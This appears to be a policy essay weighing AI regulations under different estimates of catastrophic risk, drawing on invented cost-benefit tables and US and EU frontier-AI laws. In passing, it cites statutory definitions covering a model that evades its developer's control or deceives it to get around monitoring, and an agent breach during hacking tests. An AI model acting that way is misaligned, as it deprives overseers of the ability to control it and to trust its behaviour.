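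If she is right, work against disinformation or unfair surveillance also reduces existential risk, and there is much less reason to argue about whether one concern distracts from the other. The size of the reduction depends on how much trust helps a society recover from a shock. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe global shock this decade, and that the shock has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing permanent collapse if people trust each other, but a 3-in-1,000 chance if AI has damaged that trust. A rule that repaired half of the damage would reduce the risk of collapse by 1 in 10,000. If a collapse would kill half of all Americans, that reduction would be worth about $170 billion at $10 million a life. But nobody has measured how trust affects recovery, and if it makes no difference, repairing it would not reduce the risk of collapse.

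Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites the coronavirus pandemic as an example of how quickly a crisis can spread. However, most economies recovered from the pandemic, and interconnection also helped people to respond, through trade and communication. She also accepts that researchers don't yet know how to measure accumulated harm or identify the point at which it becomes dangerous. Until they do, almost any campaigner can claim that their cause helps to prevent the end of civilisation.

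### Comparing five measures under three views

It is easier to agree on whether a measure would help under every view of the risk than on which view is correct. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend distinguishing the evaluation of particular risks from the politics around them. A calculation can help with the evaluation, as long as everyone can see its assumptions.

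All the numbers in the following example are invented. A catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, and three people disagree about how serious the dangers are:

- The sceptic expects AI to do $100 billion of ordinary harm over the next decade and puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent.
- The ethicist expects $400 billion of ordinary harm and agrees with the sceptic about catastrophe.
- The doomer expects $100 billion of ordinary harm but puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent.

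They agree about what each measure would achieve and what it would cost, including any benefits of AI that people would lose:

| Measure | Ordinary harm prevented | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3% | 2% | $2 billion |
| Independent audits | 6% | 5% | $5 billion |
| Whistleblower protection | 2% | 1% | $1 billion |
| Limits on open release | 5% | 10% | $30 billion |
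| One-year pause | 10% | 25% | $200 billion |

The reductions are fractions of the original chance, so a pause would cut the doomer's 5 per cent to 3.75 per cent. For the sceptic, audits prevent $6 billion of ordinary harm and $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm. After subtracting the $5 billion cost, the net benefit is $2 billion. The same calculation for each measure gives these net benefits, in billions of dollars:

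| Measure | Sceptic | Ethicist | Doomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +1.4 | +10.4 | +21 |
| Independent audits | +2 | +20 | +51 |
| Whistleblower protection | +1.2 | +7.2 | +11 |
| Limits on open release | −23 | −8 | +75 |
| One-year pause | −185 | −155 | +60 |

For all three people, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection are better than doing nothing. Each would leave the sceptic $1 billion better off even if the chance of catastrophe were zero. That margin is small, and the sceptic would oppose audits if they cost $8 billion. People who want broad support for a rule therefore have a good reason to keep its cost low.

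The limits and the pause move most in the ranking, coming last for the sceptic and the ethicist but first for the doomer. Someone who expects $100 billion of ordinary harm should support the limits if the chance of catastrophe is above 1.25 per cent, and the pause if it is above 3.8 per cent. For someone who expects $400 billion of ordinary harm, these thresholds fall to 0.5 and 3.2 per cent. In this example, concern about present harms therefore strengthens the case for a pause only slightly.

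The doomer's support for a pause also depends on whether the pause works. If a more careless country took the lead because of a pause, the chance of catastrophe might rise by a twentieth instead of falling by a quarter. The doomer would then lose $240 billion, more than the sceptic loses from a pause that works.

Some of the conflict returns if the legislature has time to pass only two measures. Assuming the benefits of the measures add up, the sceptic and the ethicist would choose audits and incident reporting, which are worth $72 billion to the doomer. The doomer would prefer the limits and the pause, which are worth $135 billion to them. Audits and reporting are the natural compromise because everyone gains from them, but the doomer would give up almost half the value they expect from the other pair.

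### Discounting and the worst-off

The table gives a loss in the distant future the same weight as one today. Governments usually discount future costs and benefits, partly because money invested now can grow. Suppose the catastrophe would happen in 20 years, while the other harms and costs are immediate. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, the doomer's expected loss from catastrophe falls from $1 trillion to about $258 billion. The pause then loses $125 billion, and the limits on open release gain less than $1 billion. The first three measures remain worthwhile for everyone.

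The expected date of the catastrophe matters as much as the discount rate. At 7 per cent, the doomer should favour the pause only if the catastrophe is less than about four years away. At 2 per cent, the limit is almost 14 years. The dispute about discounting therefore matters to someone who expects disaster in the 2040s, but not to someone who expects it within two years. Many philosophers also reject discounting deaths merely because they happen later. An official who agrees could discount financial losses but count future deaths in full.

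Giving extra weight to the worst-off can also change the result. Suppose half of the ordinary harm falls on them and officials count each dollar of that half three times, so that the total ordinary harm counts double. For the ethicist, limits on open release then gain $12 billion instead of losing $8 billion.

But the limits might also take free models away from people who can't afford commercial ones. If half of the $30 billion cost falls on the worst-off, that cost doubles too, and the limits lose $18 billion. Concern for the poor doesn't automatically favour action against present harms, because officials also have to consider who bears its cost. They should apply the same weight to a catastrophe, which may hurt the poor most.

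Some harms don't belong in such a table. A person who loses a job because of racial bias has suffered an injustice, even if employers saved more money than the victim lost. Governments can forbid discrimination as a matter of rights and use calculations to choose among the remaining measures.

### Where the aims really conflict

Some measures that protect people from one danger expose them to another. The clearest case is open release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Outside researchers can examine an open model for bias, and small companies can adapt it without depending on a large supplier. Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself to investigate the July breach. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't take it back if someone finds a way to build weapons with it.

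Present harms can be a reason for or against restricting open models. People use these models to make sexual images of others without consent, so someone concerned only with today's victims could still favour limits. But if criminals can download an equally capable model from another country, a domestic restriction prevents little misuse and keeps most of its drawbacks. A government could restrict only models that add a serious new danger, but it would need reliable tests to identify them.

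Public scrutiny can conflict with safety in a similar way. Arnold and Toner want developers to disclose information about training data, internal tests and risk management. Most of this would help victims and regulators without helping attackers. For example, a table showing that a hiring system rejects women more often than men would not help anyone build a weapon. But publishing the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen could help attackers, and publishing some research methods would help a rival go faster.

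Developers could publish the first kind of information and show the second only to independent auditors. Arnold and Toner suggest a public body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The public would still have to trust people who had seen evidence it could not. A developer would also be tempted to classify embarrassing results as dangerous, so someone else should decide what stays secret.

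Safety rules may also entrench the largest firms. If an audit costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a company with $20 million spends half. The smaller company may leave the market even if its model is safe. Governments could exempt small developers or pay for their audits. Exempting them is riskier, because a small developer can still release a dangerous model and is less able to pay for the damage.

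People who fear a race between developers might accept this concentration, since the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that fewer competitors would take more care. Kasirzadeh's scenario gives a reason to resist it, because a handful of companies control the most capable AI and the resulting inequality helps make society fragile. A licensing rule could therefore reduce the decisive risk while increasing the accumulative one. Subsidised audits would drive out fewer small firms, but they would also do less to slow a race.

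## Which rules for frontier developers depend on believing the risk is extreme?

Several governments have enacted measures close to those that the sceptic, the ethicist and the doomer could all support. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union regulates them under its AI Act. These laws define the harms they cover, so we can check how severe a danger someone has to believe in to support them.

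### How the laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to a very harmful incident. The incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than $1 billion of property. The model also has to do one of three things:

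- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The revised text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats this definition. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

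The world's population is about 160 million times the threshold of fifty people, and Hurricane Katrina did 125 times as much damage as the financial threshold of $1 billion. A law of this kind would break even if it cost the industry $10 million a year and prevented one billion-dollar incident a century.

| Law | Smallest harm covered | Does it name loss of control? | Main duties | Reason given |
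|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses | Yes | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, and developers' voluntary reporting is inconsistent |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Yes | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement every two years | Same as California, without a list of particular dangers |
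| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Yes | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | New technologies need safeguards, according to the House sponsor |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No fixed number; one death can count as a serious incident | Yes, in the code | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | Harm from one model can spread widely |

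The heaviest American duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day Illinois's first duties begin.

All three state laws list a model evading control as only one of three routes to a catastrophe. Someone who considers that route science fiction could delete it, and every duty would still apply because of the other two, weapons and cyberattacks. Supporting the laws does require believing that an AI incident could seriously hurt dozens of people, but not that one is likely, since "foreseeable and material" sets no minimum probability.

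In the findings that give its reasons, California's legislature expresses "concern" that AI systems could have dangerous capabilities, and names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's legislature mentions catastrophic risks in its findings without naming any. Both also cite public trust, competition and the need to tell officials about incidents promptly. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, and said governments had responded to each by building safeguards instead of banning it, the Daily Herald reports. The bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It passed the House 110 to 0, and it is unlikely that all 110 representatives expect AI to destroy humanity.

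The European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which calls for them to assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

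None of the state laws specifies how safe a model has to be. A developer chooses its own danger thresholds, publishes them and then has to follow them. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and lets buyers decide. The comparison is apt, but letting buyers decide doesn't protect those who aren't buyers, such as a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack without having bought anything from the developer.

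### A voluntary accord and no federal statute

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments resemble the Illinois audit, but no court can enforce them. The accord does little to solve the competitive problem, because a company can break a promise it finds burdensome and lose only some of its reputation.

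Trump wanted an outside auditor at each company, though two weeks earlier he had blamed a conspiracy for public alarm about AI. He evidently didn't need to share that alarm to support outside audits.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, as Keith (2026) confirmed on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Much of the federal argument has been about pre-emption, or federal law overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The other attempts are a White House legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase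 State AI* (2026) points out.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would remain in force. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

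People on both sides of the pre-emption dispute can agree on how large the risk is. In February the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", although its threshold and main duties were close to California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is also a Republican. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive to follow.

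### What licensing would require

A licence differs from these laws because an official can refuse it. New York's rule resembles a licence in form, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement. But the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires that statement to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, not whether the model is safe.

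A threat of extinction isn't necessary to justify licensing frontier models, since governments already license aircraft and medicines that could kill hundreds or thousands of people. Advocates of licensing assume that some harms are too large or permanent to deal with after release, and that tests can identify enough of the dangerous models in advance. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023, when frontier models could do much less than they can now.

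The risk needed to justify licensing depends mainly on how long licences delay useful products. Suppose licensing costs the public $20 billion a year and would prevent one in five AI disasters that would each kill a million people. By the break-even rule, licensing is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a disaster is at least 1 in 100. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, licensing costs a hundred times what it saves. A quicker process that cost $200 million a year would break even at that lower chance.

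The quality of the tests matters just as much. A regulator that can't tell safe models from dangerous ones will either approve nearly all of them or block many harmless ones. A higher risk estimate doesn't solve this problem, though it makes a mistaken refusal easier to justify.

### What compulsory pacing would require

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. The first step requires no stronger belief about the risk than an audit does, and Anthropic committed to it alone.

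The other two steps depend on urgency. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, safety researchers may soon have too little time to understand one model before the next arrives. If progress is slower, they can do the same work without developers slowing down. The case for pacing would then weaken even if the eventual danger were just as great.

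The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more detailed plan. The plan would reserve minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. It would also limit which models companies could use for research and cap the risk they could run each month. In its worked example, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, and the chance of losing control at full speed is 75 per cent.

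A monthly ceiling on risk would automatically restrict developers less if the danger were smaller. Suppose the ceiling were 1 per cent a month and the total risk were spread evenly over 18 months. A total risk of 75 per cent would be about 7.4 per cent a month, so developers would have to slow down a great deal or become much safer. A total risk of 25 per cent would be about 1.6 per cent a month, still over the ceiling. A total risk of 1 per cent would be below 0.06 per cent a month, so developers would not have to change anything to meet the ceiling.

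A sceptic could therefore accept the ceiling in principle and expect it not to restrict developers. But someone has to calculate the monthly risk, and no validated method exists, so the ceiling's effect would depend on the regulator's own view of p(doom). A regulator who shared the AI Futures Project's judgments would slow the industry sharply, while one who shared the sceptic's would do nothing.

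### One calculation at two levels of risk

Gan's working paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026) shows which parts of a pacing policy depend on the size of the risk. Gan asks whether a company that has to do more safety work should take the computing power from its customers or from its researchers who make models more capable. The company initially gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

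The main policy lets a regulator reduce the value of customers' services by 11.5 per cent over the 18 months. If the company spread the extra safety work evenly, that reduction would raise the safety share from 5 to almost 15 per cent. Doing more of the work early is better, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the remaining danger. This early-weighted version cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial chance is lower.

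The two results are more alike than they look. The model adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Extra safety work removes about half of H in both cases. The last row below extends the same halving to a much lower risk.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | H at full speed | H with more safety work | Chance with more safety work | Reduction |
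|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.71 | 51% | 24 points |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 14% | 11 points |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

The choice of who should give up computing power is the same whether the risk is 75 or 25 per cent. Slowing capability research delays the moment when the company finishes it and can turn that computing power over to customers. If customers could then use more than about 63.5 per cent of the total, taking computing power from them now sacrifices less than the delay would. If they could use less, capability research should give up some too. This threshold doesn't depend on the risk because a smaller danger shrinks the benefit of both options in the same proportion.

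Whether the policy is worthwhile does depend on the risk. Customers give up the same 11.5 per cent in every row, but the risk falls by 24 points in the first row and half a point in the last. Cutting the risk of human extinction by half a point would still be well worth it under the break-even rule, although a sceptic could put the starting risk far below 1 per cent.

Gan calls the results a "conditional scenario" and says they are not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The 75 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, as does a judgment that Gan takes to mean that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 per cent. On that interpretation, safety research is very productive. If it is less productive, the same sacrifice reduces the risk by less. The answer on funding also depends on the company. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73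 per cent of its spending on computing goes to something other than paying customers, and at that level, taking computing power from capability research is the better option in the model.

### What a long pause or a ban would require

A pause gives up AI's benefits for as long as it lasts. To save more lives than it loses, a longer pause therefore has to cut the risk of extinction by more:

| Length of pause | Cut in extinction risk needed if AI would save 1 in 200 people a year | Cut needed if AI would save 1 in 2,000 |
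|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 5 years | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 20 years | 10 points | 1 point |

In the middle column, a five-year pause must cut the risk by more than 1 percentage point to be justified, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can't justify it even if it would work perfectly. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent can, provided the pause removes at least a quarter of it. The right-hand column requires a much smaller reduction, so someone who thinks the risk is modest and expects little from AI medicine could consistently want a long pause.

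Lifland and other supporters of a pause also assume that the time would be useful and that the most important competitors would stop too. The first assumption is weaker if the risk is less urgent, because researchers would have less relevant models to study during a pause long before dangerous systems exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, calling in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for an international treaty that would put the world's advanced AI chips under supervision. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, or to publish research on more powerful AI techniques. Eight such chips would take roughly a thousand years to train a model large enough for the American laws to cover. Yudkowsky and Soares also think other countries should be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre by force if a country outside the treaty built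 one and ignored warnings.

These terms follow from their premises. If superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and nobody knows how many more improvements it would take to build it, even a small secret project is intolerable. If the probability is lower, enforcement is the first term to become hard to justify. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Few would risk that to prevent a disaster they thought had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. If the worst likely outcome were a million deaths rather than extinction, the treaty could cause more harm than it prevented.

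A ban on superintelligence alone would cost less than the full treaty because companies could still improve and sell ordinary AI systems. It could also be justified without assuming a high probability of catastrophe, on the grounds that no company has the right to expose everyone to even a small chance of extinction without their consent. But people impose small risks on strangers every time they drive, so anyone making this argument has to explain why the rule is different when everyone's lives are at stake. Many people would find that difference obvious, but they would still need some reason to think the risk is real. Otherwise the principle would forbid almost any experiment that somebody feared.

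### Do light rules give false comfort?

If the risk is extreme, a law that makes companies publish their plans may do little except reassure people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group made a similar complaint about a House draft in June, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The text of the state laws partly supports this objection. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face breach was too small to qualify under any of them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But it excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were being tested on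 hacking, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had also designed the test to elicit deception. The breach, the best-known AI incident of 2026, might therefore not have triggered a duty to report.

The penalties are also low. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Developers can redact trade secrets, and the incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. From 2027 Californians will get an annual summary without the companies' names.

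Supporters can reply that strengthening a weak law is easier than starting with no law. New York cut the time for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois then added audits. Officials who receive reports will also learn what to ask for next. But laws can also become weaker. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with one based on giving notice, before the earlier law had survived a court challenge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

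The objection is most serious when a light federal law also prevents stricter state ones. The June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years. According to Keith, Fiefia objected at a panel discussion in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal law that only set minimum requirements would avoid most of this problem, because a state that thought them too weak could add its own. People who fear extinction therefore have good reason to oppose a light federal law if it blocks stricter state ones. Otherwise they have little reason to oppose it, unless they think it would use up the political support for something better.

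### Do the rules and the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics say AI companies warn about extinction to get rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, to advertise how powerful their products are, or to distract people from present harms.

The blog Astral Codex Ten rejects these theories. It points out that researchers with no stake in the companies are worried too, citing the AI Impacts survey and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to protect. In 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, and Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that governments should regulate AI.

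This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. The claim that independent experts are just as worried as company staff is less well supported, because the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents the companies' own researchers. A financial interest can also encourage reassurance as well as alarm. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

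Sincere people can still write rules that benefit themselves. In the same 2015 post, Altman hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and most founders probably consider themselves good guys. An industry agreement to slow down would also look a lot like a cartel. The important policy question is who each rule burdens.

The state laws do fairly well by this standard. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York exempts universities' academic research. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents, but a company that can train a model with 10²⁶ operations isn't small in any ordinary sense. Schruers's objection that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses may be true of the many state laws on how people use AI, but it is a weak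 objection to these three.

A different Illinois bill favoured developers. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both documents would therefore not have had to pay for a disaster caused by mere carelessness. The RAISE Act, by contrast, leaves victims' existing legal rights intact.

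### Would rivals abroad gain?

Disclosure and audit requirements largely avoid the objection that a country that slows its own developers may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Writing a safety framework takes lawyers and researchers some time, but it doesn't divert chips from training. New York's law also covers any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based, so a foreign company that wanted New York customers would have the same duties.

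The trade group that Schruers leads estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence of what a law for a handful of frontier developers costs.

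Pacing could erase a country's lead if that lead is short. In Gan's scenario, a company that halves the share of its computing power used for capability research finishes only 4.1 months later, because its total computing power keeps growing. The AI Futures Project assumes that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A country with that much of a lead could stay ahead despite the delay, but a three-month lead would be lost.

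The company could also take the computing power from customers, which in the model doesn't delay new capabilities. But Gan models a single company. In a real market, customers who got worse service might move to a competitor, unless every competitor had to follow the same rule.

Some people oppose regulation because of the race with China, which matters most if AI will soon give its owner decisive economic or military power. Anyone who expects that has accepted the first half of the argument for extreme risk, that AI systems will become extremely powerful. They can still think such systems will be easy to control, but they can't dismiss the danger by calling AI an ordinary technology.

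A long pause by one country is most vulnerable to this objection. Most supporters of long pauses and bans therefore want an international agreement, so the strength of their case depends on whether compliance can be verified as well as on the risk.

### Does the externality argument justify regulating everything?

Almost every business, even a bakery, imposes some burden on strangers, so that alone can't justify requiring a safety framework. Ordinary software is a harder case because the losses can be large. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion, yet California does not require CrowdStrike to publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes.

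An externality justifies a rule only if the uncompensated harm is large, liability can't deal with it, and the rule prevents more harm than it causes. A bakery doesn't meet the first condition, because the harm it could do is small and its insurer can usually pay for it. Much ordinary software doesn't meet the second, because customers suffer most of the damage and can sue or choose another supplier.

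CrowdStrike may well pass all three tests, since its outage affected passengers and patients who never bought its product. To be consistent, supporters of AI rules should accept similar treatment for some other software. But disclosure is more valuable for frontier models than for ordinary programs, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it.

Opponents can reasonably worry that the limits won't last. California's legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may become dangerous too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Every year, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. An update could expand the law, but it could also narrow it, since 10²⁶ operations may one day be routine for harmless models. The three tests should apply again to any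 extension.

### The weakest premise for each measure

In this table, "extreme" means both catastrophic and probable. Each premise is the least someone would have to believe to support a well-designed version of the measure.

| Measure | Weakest premise that supports it | Does the risk have to be extreme? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and test results | Developers know things about their models' dangers that outsiders need to know | No |
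| Incident reporting | Serious incidents happen, and developers sometimes have reasons to keep quiet | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff may see dangers that their employer would prefer to hide | No |
| Independent audits | A developer could break its safety promises without anyone outside noticing | No |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Developers would otherwise avoid paying for some of the harm they cause | No |
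| Power to shut down a system | A system could do serious damage faster than a court could act | No |
| Licensing | Some large harms are irreversible, and tests can identify many dangerous models without blocking many safe ones | No, if licences are quick and cheap |
| Moving computing power to safety research | The research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to justify worse service for customers | No, if the sacrifice is small |
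| Compulsory pacing | Dangerous abilities may arrive within a few years, and safety work needs more time than competition allows | Usually |
| A pause of several years | The chance of extinction is at least a few per cent, the time would reduce it, and the main rivals would stop too | Yes, unless AI's benefits are small |
| An international ban backed by force | Superintelligence would probably cause extinction, nobody will soon know how to make it safe, and countries can enforce the ban | Yes |
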